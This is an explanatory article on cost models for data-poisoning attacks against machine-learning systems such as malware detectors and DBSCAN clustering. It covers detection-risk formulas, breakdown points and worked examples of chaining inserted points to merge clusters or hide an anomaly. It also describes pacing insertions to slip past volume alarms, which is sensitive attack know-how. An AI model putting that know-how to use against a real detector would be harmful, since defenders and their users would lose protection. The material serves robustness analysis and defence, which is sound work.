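# Attack cost models for data poisoning: the number of inserted points and the risk of detection

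## What is an attack cost model in data poisoning?

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine learning system's training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker. An attack cost model is an assumption about what this tampering costs the attacker. The most common model assigns a cost of one unit to each data point the attacker adds and no cost to anything else. Researchers need such an assumption to assess how robust a system is, because hardly any system is robust against an attacker who can add unlimited data.

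A security company building a malware detector collects program files, trains a model to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones, and retrains it every so often because malware changes. Some of the files come from platforms where anyone may submit a file for scanning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives this as a realistic setting for poisoning, since attackers can submit files too. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a similar episode on the scanning platform VirusTotal, in which somebody used a code-altering tool to turn one piece of ransomware into many variants. Some of the variants could not run, yet they still counted as members of the same ransomware family.

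The learner is the algorithm that turns the collected files into a detector, and the defender is the company that runs it. Each file becomes a training data point, which is a list of measured features. In supervised learning, the point also has a label, such as "harmful". An unsupervised learner gets no labels and might group files into families by similarity (clustering), or learn what normal files look like and flag files that differ (anomaly detection). NIST lists poisoning attacks on both kinds of unsupervised learner, including one on a method that clusters malware by behaviour.

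The attacker can insert new data points by adding files to the collection, or modify existing points by changing the features or labels of files already in it. NIST's definition of data poisoning covers both, but work that counts points mostly allows only insertion, because an attacker can submit a file with an account but would have to break into the company's own store to change one. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) exclude modification for this reason in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*.

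Attackers also differ in their goals. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) supplied much of the vocabulary, using an intrusion detector as its example. A targeted attack concerns one point or a few, such as a particular program that the attacker wants to pass as harmless. An indiscriminate attack has a looser goal, such as causing so many errors of every kind that the company switches the detector off. The paper treats this as a spectrum. At the targeted end, the attacker may want everything else to keep working. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) defines the goal as changing the prediction for one test sample while leaving all the others intact, with a typical budget of about 1% of the training data.

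### Why the analysis needs a cost

A deliberately crude detector makes the point. Suppose each file gets one score between −10 and 10, and the detector flags files whose score lies far from the average of everything submitted. There are 1,000 clean files, and their average is 0. An attacker who inserts m files, each with a score of 10, moves the average to

10m / (1000 + m).

With 1,000 inserted files the average is 5, and with 9,000 it is 9. An attacker who can insert unlimited files can bring the average as close to 10 as they like, and malware that scores 9 then looks ordinary. It is therefore more informative to ask how far an attacker can move the detector with a fixed number of files than whether they can move it at all. With 50 files, they can move it by about 0.48.

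The same holds for much less crude learners. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) studied learners that fit a model by minimising a convex loss, a penalty for errors with no false minima. The attacker picks a target model and adds points one at a time. They measured the gap between the learned model and the target as the largest difference in loss on any possible point, and proved that, under suitable conditions, this gap shrinks at a rate of about log T / T after T insertions. Given enough points, the attacker can get arbitrarily close to any model the learner could have produced from some set of data.

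Sometimes an attacker needs to insert only one point. If the scores in the crude detector had no upper limit, one file with a large enough score could raise the average by any amount. So the number of inserted points means little unless we also know which points the attacker may insert and which of them the defender removes before training.

Some authors include the limit in their definition of poisoning. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from noise partly on the grounds that a poisoner works within a prescribed budget and chooses which examples to target. Under noise, there is no prescribed budget, and a random mechanism determines, as each example arises, whether an adversary gets a chance to tamper with it.

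### Three forms of the attacker's problem

P is the set of inserted points, |P| is their number, and D(P) is the damage after the learner trains on the clean data together with P. The attacker's problem has three formulations in the literature.

- Minimum count: minimise |P| subject to D(P) ≥ τ, where τ is the damage that counts as success.
- Budget: maximise D(P) subject to |P| ≤ B.
- Weighted: maximise D(P) − λ|P|, where λ is the price of one point in units of damage.

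*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) presents all three forms together. Machine teaching is the study of designing training data so that a learner arrives at a chosen model, and poisoning is the case where the teacher is hostile. Every form has a second optimisation nested inside the first, because D(P) depends on the model that the learner fits to the poisoned data. This nesting causes most of the computational difficulty.

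The first two forms carry the same information. Let V(B) be the greatest damage possible with at most B points. V never falls as B grows, because an attacker need not use the whole budget. The minimum count is the smallest B at which V(B) reaches τ. In the crude detector, suppose that success means moving the average by at least 1. A budget of 111 files moves it by 0.999 and a budget of 112 by 1.007, so the minimum count is 112. Because V never falls, an analyst can find the minimum count by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets instead of trying every one. The two forms are also close in practice. Suya and colleagues' procedure adds one point at a time, and the attacker can stop it either when the budget runs out or when the model is near enough to the target.

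The argument holds only if the attacker may insert at most B points. If the attacker must insert exactly B points, V can in principle fall as B increases, because a forced extra point might help the learner.

Any solution of the weighted form also solves the budget form when the budget equals the number of points that solution uses, because a set that did more damage with no more points would also score higher in the weighted form. The converse fails, since some solutions of the budget form do not solve the weighted form for any weight. Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) states the general result that whatever the multiplier method finds is a true solution, but it is not guaranteed to find one for every problem.

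| Inserted points | Greatest damage | Minus cost, λ = 1 | Minus cost, λ = 3 | Minus cost, λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 1 | −2 |

The best choice is three points when λ is below 10/3 and none when it is above. No value of λ makes one or two points the best choice, even though two is the fewest points that do damage of 2. Counts are skipped in this way when damage jumps late, as it does here, where the third point adds more damage than the first two together. In the crude detector, each added file moves the average slightly less than the one before, so every count is the best choice at some value of λ (about 0.00809 for 112 files).

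The weighted form also requires knowing how much damage an attacker would give up to insert one fewer point, which nobody can observe. Its advantage is flexibility. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, adds the attacker's effort to a penalty for falling short of the intended harm. When the attacker must hit the goal exactly, the penalty is infinite, which turns the weighted form back into the minimum-count form.

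### The budget form in two studies

Experimenters mostly use the budget form because they can fix the number of points, run their best attack and measure the result. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) assume the attacker knows all n clean points and the defender's method, and can add εn points. The defender first removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. In their first set of experiments, the defender knows the true centre of each class, which no real defender does, and discards points too far from it.

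Even so, a small budget did a lot of harm on one dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted 25,000 IMDB reviews into positive and negative, and inserting 750 reviews (ε = 0.03) raised its test error from 12% to 23%. On 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, they inserted about 3,900 images (ε = 0.3), but no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%. They also calculated that, if some approximations hold, no possible attack of that size could push it above 7%. They attribute the difference to the text data's many irrelevant features, which let an attacker do harm with points that don't look like outliers.

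The damage depends as much on the filter as on the data. When the filter had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, the same 30% budget raised the error on the images to 40%. So the damage from a budget of 3% or 30% can be stated only for a specific dataset and defence.

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, varied the attacker's budget, meaning the number of inserted points. Logistic regression is a standard classifier that outputs a probability for each class. Their attacker inserts points equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the clean training set, with labels that alternate between the two classes. The attacker chooses only the features, and aims to make the model's loss on the clean training data as large as possible. There is no outlier filter. The figures below are drops in test accuracy, in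 percentage points, for four of their eight datasets, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Dataset | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banknote (forgeries) | 13.2 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| Smarket (stock index) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Damage generally grows with the budget, as expected from the argument about V, but the pattern of growth differs a lot between datasets. Every increase adds damage on Banknote, while nearly all the damage on Spambase comes with the first 5%. Smarket is the exception because the clean model was right only 51% of the time, so there was little accuracy to destroy.

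The row for Spambase is flat partly because it measures damage as lost accuracy, while the attacker was maximising loss. The loss kept rising, from about 908 at the smallest budget to 998 at the largest. A model's confidence can fall sharply while few of its predictions change. The extra points therefore did more damage only if the analyst defines damage as loss rather than lost accuracy.

A 15% budget, or about 62 poisoning points on a training set of roughly 410, was enough to reduce the Banknote model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, which gives an upper limit on the minimum count. The 10% column gives no lower limit, because Costa and colleagues found these attacks with a local search that can miss better ones. They also tried to find provably optimal attacks, but none of their 128 runs certified one within the hour allowed. The sweep gives the true minimum count only if each step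 solves the budget problem exactly. With an attack that is good but not optimal, it gives the number of points that attack needs.

### Count and share, cost and damage

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) defines the poisoned share as m/(n + m), where m is the number of inserted points and n is the number of clean points. Steinhardt et al., Lu et al., and Costa et al. divide by the clean points alone, so ε = m/n. The two measures are nearly equal at small budgets. For example, 750 reviews added to 25,000 are 3% of the clean data and 2.9% of the total. The gap grows with the budget, so ε = 0.3 corresponds to a poisoned share of 23%, and ε = 1 to a share of one half.

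The same number of inserted points can be a very different share of the dataset, depending on the dataset's size. If the malware company trains on 25,000 files, 750 submissions are 3% of the total. If it trains on 25 million, they are 0.003%. The right unit depends on what limits the attacker. Count suits an attacker with a fixed number of accounts, and share suits one who controls a fixed proportion of the sources.

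Attack cost is also separate from the damage to the defender. Zhu gives each its own term, a running cost for the attacker's effort and a terminal cost for how far the final model falls short of the intended harm. In the malware case, the cost might be 750 submitted files, and the damage might be one missed program or a thousand. A low minimum count means that an attack takes little effort, but the severity of the attack depends on how the analyst defined D.

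The number of inserted points also does not necessarily measure money or labour. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* considers training data that come from networked sensors. Only a few suppliers make such devices, so many of them share the same weaknesses, and an attacker who has compromised one can compromise more, and so insert more points, with negligible extra money or labour. The usual reason for still counting each point in the cost model is the risk that it will expose the attack.

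## Why assume that the attacker wants to insert as few points as possible?

Researchers who count inserted points give four reasons: more points may expose the attack, the attacker controls only part of the data, each point takes labour or money, and a single number makes learners easy to compare. These reasons support different models. The risk of exposure and the labour or money needed for each point give the attacker a reason to insert as few as possible. Limited access caps the number of points but gives the attacker no reason to stay below the cap, since an attacker with fifty accounts gains nothing by leaving twenty idle. Easy comparison is a reason for the analyst to count points, whatever the attacker wants.

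### Access, labour and comparison

In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) limit the attacker to at most m inserted samples because the attacker has limited access to the data. They attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by what it does when it runs. They point out that an attacker who submits files to public services such as VirusTotal may control a small percentage of what a company later collects from those services. Their description of the attacker's abilities doesn't mention detection.

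In Crussell and Kegelmeyer's *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit* (2015), the number of inserted points represents the attacker's labour. They studied AnDarwin, a tool that finds plagiarised Android apps by clustering near-identical apps. An attacker can merge two clusters by inserting a series of apps that bridges the gap between them. The analyst can change the clustering settings to increase the number of points the adversary "has to craft", but the tool then misses some plagiarised apps. The phrase "has to craft" is the closest they come to giving a reason for counting points. They treat detection separately, with a second program that looks for inserted points and removes them.

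The work needed to add a point varies widely between attacks. An attacker on Malheur has to work out which features would do the most harm, then build a program that has those features and still functions as malware. Biggio and colleagues describe this second step as a potentially hard problem. With the compromised sensors and ransomware variants of the last section, by contrast, each further point takes hardly any extra work. If nearly all the work goes into setting up the attack, halving the number of points saves very little work.

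*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019) uses the number of inserted points mainly to compare learners. For each of three anomaly detectors, the dissertation estimates the fewest points an attacker would need to get one particular anomaly accepted as normal. Bhargava calls this number the adversary's effort and wants it for risk analysis, so that someone choosing a detector can judge whether it is robust enough to be useful. The dissertation concentrates on this minimum "rather than developing attacks that are designed to evade detection".

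The analysis still depends on the risk of detection. One of the three detectors uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that treats points in sparse regions as anomalies. The attack that needs the fewest points surrounds the anomaly with enough of them to make its neighbourhood dense. Bhargava dismisses this attack as easy to detect, because it creates a new cluster, and instead analyses a chain of points leading from an existing cluster to the anomaly. The chain needs at least as many points, and more the farther the anomaly is from the cluster. The reported effort is therefore a minimum only among attacks that don't create a new cluster.

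*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* notes that a defender who detects the poisoning may discard the whole training set, in which case the attack achieves nothing. But it argues that this risk often favors inserting more points and making each less extreme, because attacks that use very few points tend to need ones that look very unlike the clean points. The risk of detection justifies minimizing the number of points only under certain assumptions, which are clearest in a derivation.

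### The exposure argument

Suppose the malware company has an analyst who opens each submitted file with probability 1%, deciding separately for each file, and who recognises an inserted file on sight. One discovery is enough for the company to throw the collection away. Let p be the probability that the defender notices any given inserted point, here 1%. The attack goes undetected only if the defender misses all m points, which has probability (1 − p)^m, so the detection risk is

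R(m) = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

| Inserted points | Risk at p = 0.1% | Risk at p = 1% | Risk at p = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |

Each further point multiplies the chance of escaping detection by 1 − p, so the risk of detection always rises with the number of points, m. Among the attacks that reach the attacker's goal, the ones with the fewest points are therefore the ones with the lowest risk.

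A limit on risk also translates into a budget. If the attacker will accept a risk of at most r, then R(m) ≤ r exactly when

m ≤ log(1 − r) / log(1 − p).

With r = 5% and p = 1%, the right-hand side is 5.1, so the attacker can insert 5 points. If the analyst opens only one file in a thousand, the attacker can insert 51.

Against the crude detector of the last section, an attacker needed 112 files to move the average by 1. At p = 1%, that attack has a 68% chance of being discovered. For the risk to be at most 5%, p would have to be below about 1 in 2,200.

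None of this means that an attacker will insert as few points as they can. It means only that each point has a price. Suppose the attacker has no fixed goal and wants to move the average as far as possible, and that a discovered attack moves it by nothing. The expected shift is then the shift from m files multiplied by the chance of escaping:

10m / (1000 + m) × 0.99^m.

This is largest at 91 files, where the attacker has a 60% chance of being caught. In general, if the damage is D, the attacker maximises D × (1 − p)^m, or equivalently log D − mw, where w = −log(1 − p). The second expression is the weighted form from the last section, with damage on a logarithmic scale and w in place of λ as the penalty per point. An analyst who knew p could calculate this penalty instead of guessing it.

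### Points that differ in visibility

Inserted points seldom all look equally suspicious. If the defender notices point i with probability p_i, the risk becomes 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so minimising the risk is the same as minimising

Σ w_i, where w_i = −log(1 − p_i).

Counting the points is the special case in which all the weights are equal. When the probabilities are small, each weight is nearly the same as its probability (0.01005 for 1%), so the sum of the weights is close to the expected number of points the defender notices. At larger probabilities, the weight grows faster than the probability. A point that the defender has a 50% chance of noticing has a weight of 0.693, about the same as the total for 69 points at 1% each.

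Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, use a weighted sum of this kind for modified points. Their attacker leaves the features alone and flips labels, for example from "harmful" to "harmless". The variable z_i is 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise, and the attacker must satisfy

Σ c_i z_i ≤ C,

where c_i is the "cost (or risk)" of flipping label i from the attacker's viewpoint. If c_i is set to −log(1 − p_i) and C to −log(1 − r), this constraint limits the detection risk to r. The model is general enough to cover labour too, with c_i as the time or money that a flip takes.

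In their experiments, however, Xiao and colleagues set every c_i to 1, so the cost was simply the number of flipped labels. They trained support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin, on 200 points from each of ten datasets. On many of the datasets, flipping 20 labels (10%) was enough to raise the error of the support vector machines with curved boundaries to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

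The equal costs matter because the attack looks for flipped labels that are badly wrong according to the original classifier but fit the poisoned one. A reviewer checking labels by hand would presumably question these first, yet each flip has the same cost as one on a borderline case. If c_i measured risk, the best attack might well need more than 20 flips. The experiments show how few flips can ruin the classifier, but not how many an attacker would need to ruin it without being noticed.

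Xiao and colleagues also give two of the other reasons for counting. They are most interested in small budgets because an attacker usually controls only a small portion of the training data. They also report the percentage of flips needed to reduce each classifier to guessing. They say this percentage would interest a "cost-averse adversary", and they use it to compare classifiers. Classifiers with curved boundaries needed fewer flips than those with straight ones, although the percentage depended heavily on the dataset.

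### Too many arrivals

A defender can also notice an attack because too many points arrive, even if no single point looks odd. Suppose the malware company receives 10,000 files on an average day. If the files arrive independently, the daily total typically varies by about 100, the square root of the average. Fifty extra files would be hard to distinguish from that variation, but somebody looking at a chart of daily totals would see 500, which is five times the typical variation.

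If the company raises an alarm whenever it receives more than 10,300 files, the alarm goes off on about 0.13% of ordinary days. It goes off on 0.6% of days with 50 inserted files and on 98% of days with 500.

With an alarm on volume, the risk also grows with the number of points, but the first few dozen files add almost nothing and the risk climbs steeply around 300. An attacker who worried only about this alarm would therefore gain very little by cutting an attack from 50 files to 25. When an analyst instead inspects files one at a time, the first inserted file adds one percentage point of risk at p = 1%, and the 301st adds only 0.05 of a point, because the defender has very probably caught the attack already.

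The square-root estimate also makes detection look easier than it is. Files from a malware campaign tend to come in bursts, and if the daily number normally varies by 1,000, 500 extra files don't stand out. The attacker can also spread the 500 files over a hundred days, adding five a day. The company receives about a million files in that time, and the total typically varies by about 1,000. A check on volume therefore limits how fast the attacker inserts points at least as much as how many they insert.

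### When the exposure argument fails

The formula R(m) = 1 − (1 − p)^m holds only if the defender notices each point independently of the others. Suppose the attacker makes every file with the same tool, and the defender scans all the files for traces of such tools. The scan finds either all the inserted files or none, depending on whether it recognises the tool. The risk is then p whether the attacker inserts one file or 300. Dependence can also work against the attacker. Each of the points around Bhargava's anomaly might pass an inspection alone, but together they form a new cluster that the defender may notice.

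The assumption that all points are equally visible is harder to defend, because visibility depends on which points the attacker chooses. The 112 files in the crude detector all had the highest possible score, 10. An attacker who used files with a score of 5 would need 250 of them to move the average by 1. If the defender notices each extreme file with probability 1% and each moderate one with probability 0.1%, the risk that the defender notices at least one file is 68% for the 112 files and 22% for the 250. With the probability for extreme files still at 1%, the larger attack is safer whenever the probability for moderate files is below about 0.45%. Minimising the count can therefore lead the attacker to choose the points that a defender is most likely to notice. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* makes this objection.

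Many defenders who discover inserted points would not throw away the whole dataset. If an outlier filter removes only the points it catches, the attacker can insert extra points to make up for the ones removed. If the filter catches half of the inserted files, for example, an attacker who inserts 224 can expect 112 to get through. Detection then gives the attacker a reason to insert more points, which is the opposite of the exposure argument's conclusion.

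A defender may also need several discoveries before suspecting an attack, especially if the analyst regularly mistakes harmless files for inserted ones. If three are needed, the risk of detection for a 100-point attack at p = 1% falls from 63% to 8%, and the budget for a 5% risk rises from 5 points to 82. The count still ranks attacks correctly, since more points always mean more risk, but a budget derived from detection risk has to come with a stated assumption about what the defender does with a suspicious point.

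### The breakdown point

Long before these attacks, statisticians counted bad data points to learn how many an estimator can tolerate before its answer becomes worthless. They were not concerned with detection. Davies and Gather (2005) credit the idea of this limit, called the breakdown point, to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and a simpler version for finite samples to Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983. *Robustness and Outliers*, by García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, describes the finite-sample version as the proportion of points that one has to replace or add to drive the estimator to an extreme such as infinity.

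Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives a precise definition for replaced points. Let T be the estimator, X a dataset of n points, and b(m) the largest change in T that anyone can cause by altering at most m of the points. The breakdown point is

(1/n) × the largest m for which b(m) is finite.

The largest fraction of values that an attacker can alter without being able to move the estimate arbitrarily far is 0 for the mean, since altering one value can move the mean by any amount. For the median of 1,000 values it is 499/1,000, because the median stays within the range of the unaltered values as long as they are in the majority. No estimator that shifts by c when c is added to every value has a higher fraction than the median.

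The same contrast holds for inserted points. An attacker can break the crude detector's average with one file if scores are unbounded. Breaking a detector that used the median of the same 1,000 clean files would require inserting another 1,000, so that half of the files were poisoned. In the notation of the last section, the breakdown point is a minimum count with the damage threshold τ set to infinity, divided by the size of the dataset.

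The bad points in this definition can be arbitrarily extreme. A score of a billion counts the same as a score of 11, although the simplest outlier filter would remove the billion. The breakdown point is thus a property of the estimator alone and doesn't measure whether a defender would notice the bad points. A high breakdown point is desirable whether those points come from an attacker or from a faulty instrument. Loh also calls the breakdown point a very rough notion, because it doesn't account for how the data are distributed.

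The breakdown point is harder to use for clustering. According to García-Escudero and colleagues, it depends so much on the dataset that researchers compare methods only on data with clearly separated clusters. Its maximum is also lower. When the number of clusters is fixed, no method's breakdown point for added points can exceed the smallest cluster's share of the data, because a tight group of outliers of that size will attract a fitted cluster more strongly than the real cluster does. If the smallest malware family makes up 2% of the files, the breakdown point is at most 2%.

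Many clustering methods also determine the number of clusters from the data, and some don't estimate any parameters that could go to infinity. *Dissolution point and isolation robustness* (Hennig, 2008) proposed a measure that works for these methods too. The dissolution point is defined for each cluster and depends on the smallest number of added points that can dissolve that cluster.

To decide whether a cluster C has dissolved, the analyst clusters the enlarged dataset, ignores the added points, and compares C with each new cluster D. The similarity of the two is the number of points in both divided by the number of points in either:

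|C ∩ D| / |C ∪ D|.

A cluster has dissolved if no new cluster has a similarity to it above 1/2. Suppose a family of 10 files and a family of 8 end up in the same cluster after an attack. The merged cluster has 18 original files, so its similarity is 10/18, or 0.56, to the larger family and 8/18, or 0.44, to the smaller. Only the smaller family has dissolved. The threshold of 1/2 is the lowest at which every cluster can dissolve.

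Hennig's companion measure, isolation robustness, concerns whether a given number of added points can join two clusters no matter how far apart they are. Crussell and Kegelmeyer's attacker wanted this kind of merger.

Both measures assume that the analyst knows which points were added, but a real defender doesn't. In *Some issues in robust clustering*, Hennig (2023) argues that data alone can't determine whether a small, distant group is a set of outliers or a legitimate cluster. The user has to decide, for instance by setting a minimum cluster size. Under such a rule, inserting more points can lower the risk of detection, contrary to the exposure argument. If the malware company treats any group of at least 20 similar files as a family and sends smaller groups to an analyst, an attacker who inserts 5 similar files attracts attention, while one who inserts 25 creates what looks like a new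 family.

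## How many inserted points does it take to change a clustering?

In published experiments, changing a clustering has taken between two and a few dozen inserted points. In one, adding two images to 990 turned three clusters into a hundred. In another, hiding one anomaly took 42 points in a training set of 700, or about 6%. Much of the difference comes from the width of the gap the attacker has to fill and the number of close neighbours the algorithm requires before a cluster can spread.

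### How a chain joins two clusters

AnDarwin, the plagiarism detector that Crussell and Kegelmeyer attacked, uses DBSCAN, and so does one of Bhargava's three anomaly detectors. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius t and a minimum number of neighbours α. A core point has at least α points within distance t, counting itself. DBSCAN builds a cluster by starting at a core point and adding everything within t of it. It then does the same from each added point that is also a core point, until there is nothing left to add. A border point lies within t of a core point but has too few neighbours to be one. It joins the cluster, but DBSCAN doesn't expand the cluster from it. Points in no cluster are anomalies.

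This procedure does not limit the size or shape of a cluster. That is useful for real data, where clusters can be long or curved, but it also lets a thin line of points connect two groups that have little in common. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) credits Dutrisac and Skillicorn with the first attack of this kind, which merges two clusters by adding points between them.

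Suppose that t is 0.4 and α is 3, and that the nearest core points of two malware families are 1.5 apart with nothing in between. An attacker inserts three files at equal intervals across the gap, so that each is 0.375 from the next. Each inserted file has one neighbour on each side, which makes three points counting itself, so all three files are core points. The chain therefore joins the two families into one cluster. Three files are enough regardless of how many members the families have. If the far end is a single anomaly instead of a second family, the chain joins it to the cluster and the detector stops flagging it.

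When α is 2 or 3, bridging a gap of width d takes ⌈d/t⌉ − 1 points, where the brackets mean rounding up. The first two of the three files merge nothing, so all the damage comes with the third. This pattern makes the weighted form of the attacker's problem skip some numbers of inserted points.

### Merging clusters of apps

In *AnDarwin*, Crussell, Gibler and Chen ran their detector on 265,359 Android apps from 17 markets. The detector represents each app as a set of features taken from its code. The similarity of two apps is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has, the ratio Hennig uses to compare clusters. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least a threshold T. Because T is a similarity, not a distance, raising it makes neighbourhoods smaller.

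AnDarwin then checks who published the apps in each cluster. If a cluster contains apps from more than one developer, somebody has presumably copied an app. An attacker who merges the clusters of two honest developers therefore causes a false accusation of copying. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a confidence attack, because the attacker wants the defender to lose faith in the tool and abandon it, or to waste time on false alarms. They point out that an analyst who clusters data of uncertain origin has little idea what the clusters would look like without tampering, and so may not notice a merger.

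Crussell and Kegelmeyer give an upper bound on the number of inserted apps it takes to join two clusters:

(1 + T) / (1 − T) − 1.

The bound corresponds to swapping features a few at a time. For example, if apps A and B have 300 features each and none in common, and T is 0.5, two inserted apps complete a chain between them. The first has 200 features from A and 100 from B. It shares 200 features with A, and the two have 400 distinct features in total, so their similarity is exactly 0.5. The second has 100 features from A and 200 from B, which makes it similar enough to both the first inserted app and B.

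In general, each step can swap a fraction (1 − T)/(1 + T) of the features, so the whole swap takes (1 + T)/(1 − T) steps. The last step arrives at the second original, which already exists, so the bound is one less than the number of steps. At T = 0.9, each step can swap one nineteenth of the features, and the bound is 18.

An attacker can use fewer apps than the formula gives, because the inserted apps don't all have to be the same size. At T = 0.5, one app with all 600 features would be enough to join the clusters, since it shares 300 of them with each original. At T = 0.9, a chain that adds features until it reaches all 600 and then removes them takes 13 apps instead of 18. When the originals are the same size, the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the number of apps an attacker needs.

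Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, extend the bound to larger values of α, which they call MinPts. The simple chain works when MinPts is 2 or 3. For larger odd values, each inserted app needs k = (MinPts − 1)/2 neighbours on each side, so the steps have to be finer. The bound for this case has the same form, with T replaced by its k-th root:

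T′ = T^(1/k).

The attacker may also have to add up to 2 × MinPts apps around the two ends of the chain to ensure both are core points. If one original has many more features than the other, the attacker first needs a series of apps that grow from the smaller size to the larger. Each app can have up to 1/T times as many features as the last, so growing from 100 features to 400 takes two apps at T = 0.5 and 14 at T = 0.9.

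The table gives the bound for several thresholds, rounded up and excluding the extra apps at the ends. The last column gives the most new features a plagiarist can add to a copy of a 300-feature app while keeping it a neighbour of the original.

| Threshold T | Inserted apps, MinPts 2 or 3 | Inserted apps, MinPts 5 | Padding on a copy of 300 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 300 |
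| 0.7 | 5 | 11 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 17 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 | 33 |

Raising T from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the attack nine times as hard by this measure. But a plagiarist then needs to add only 34 features to a copied app to escape, down from 301. Raising MinPts has a similar drawback. The clusters in Crussell and Kegelmeyer's test set have about five apps on average, and an isolated cluster of five has no core point once MinPts is 6. They therefore conclude that an analyst who relies on DBSCAN alone has limited recourse.

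Crussell and Kegelmeyer inserted up to about 1,200 apps into a test set of 273 randomly chosen clusters, which had 1,394 apps in total. They report that even a small number of merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. The choice of clusters matters as much as the number of inserted apps. Merging two clusters of 50 apps wrongly puts 2,500 pairs of apps together, while merging two clusters of 5 wrongly pairs only 25, although two inserted apps can be enough for either merge. They therefore compared several orders of attack, such as merging the largest clusters first or the most similar ones first.

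The apparent damage also depends on how it is measured. Besides accuracy, Crussell and Kegelmeyer used standard measures of agreement between two clusterings. One of these, the adjusted Rand index, fell much faster than two of the others. The minimum number of inserted points needed to cause a given drop in agreement therefore depends on which measure is used.

They also looked for accidental merges, in which a chain between two clusters also joins a third, and found none. They attribute this to the app data being sparse and expect that such merges could lower the attacker's cost in denser data.

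Their clean-up program is a classifier that tries to recognise inserted apps by how much of an outlier each app is on several measures. The defender trains it by carrying out the attack on one part of the data, then applies it to another part. The defender has to guess how many merges the attacker has made, but the clean-up was effective as long as the guess was too low rather than too high. Training on as few as five merges gave near-perfect recovery of accuracy. The clean-up was less stable when the attacker had made many merges and had started with the clusters that had the most original apps.

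This is encouraging, but in every test the defender trained the classifier on the same merge order that the attacker used. Crussell and Kegelmeyer leave the more realistic case, in which the defender doesn't know the attacker's strategy, to future work. They also tested only the kind of chain their formula is based on. A chain of apps that grow and then shrink would contain unusually large apps, which might be easier or harder for the classifier to recognise.

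### Hiding a single anomaly

Bhargava asks for the minimum count when the attacker wants one anomaly a to end up in an existing cluster C. If A is the set of inserted points, the problem is

minimise |A| subject to a ∈ C.

The attacker can't change the anomaly itself. In Bhargava's example, a thief wants to make one large purchase with a stolen credit card and gains nothing by making it smaller.

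The proposed attack places core points at intervals of t on the straight line from the cluster to the anomaly. Two core points that are t apart can share the same α points, packed in between them, so the attacker needs α points for every 2t of distance. If d is the distance from the anomaly to the nearest point of the cluster, the estimate is

|A| = α × ⌈d / (2t)⌉.

The ratio d/(2t) has to be rounded up before it is multiplied by α. For a gap of 0.5 with t = 0.4 and α = 30, the unrounded formula gives about 19 points, but the attacker needs one core point in the gap, and Bhargava allows 30 points for it. For the gap of 1.5 from the earlier example, d/(2t) is 1.875, which rounds up to 2, so the estimate is 60 points.

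The attacker needs only 30 points here, half the 60 that Bhargava presents as the minimum for an attacker who knows the distribution of the data but not the data themselves. Fewer points are enough because three core points can share neighbours just as two can. For example, if the cluster's nearest core point is at 0 and the anomaly is at 1.5, the attacker can insert one point at 0.4, 28 at 0.8 and one at 1.2.

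- The point at 0.4 has 30 points within reach: itself, the 28, and the cluster's nearest point.
- Each point at 0.8 has 30: the 28 and the two single points.
- The point at 1.2 has 30: itself, the 28, and the anomaly.

All of them are core points, and 30 inserted points are enough to join the anomaly to the cluster. No chain can cross this gap with fewer, since it needs a core point in the middle that is out of reach of both ends. Over a long gap, the same layout needs about two thirds as many points as the estimate. The earlier chain of three files at α = 3 was also shorter than the estimate for its gap, which is 6.

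So the estimate, like Crussell and Kegelmeyer's formula, is an upper bound on the minimum number of inserted points. Overestimating that minimum is the dangerous error when assessing a detector, because it makes the detector look more robust than it is.

An attacker who knows the training data can insert even fewer points. The gap may already contain a few clean points that are too sparse to form a cluster but close enough to serve as neighbours. Bhargava subtracts their expected number from the estimate, assuming that the distances of clean points from the cluster's centre are normally distributed. If the gap is expected to contain 12 clean points, the estimate falls from 60 to 48.

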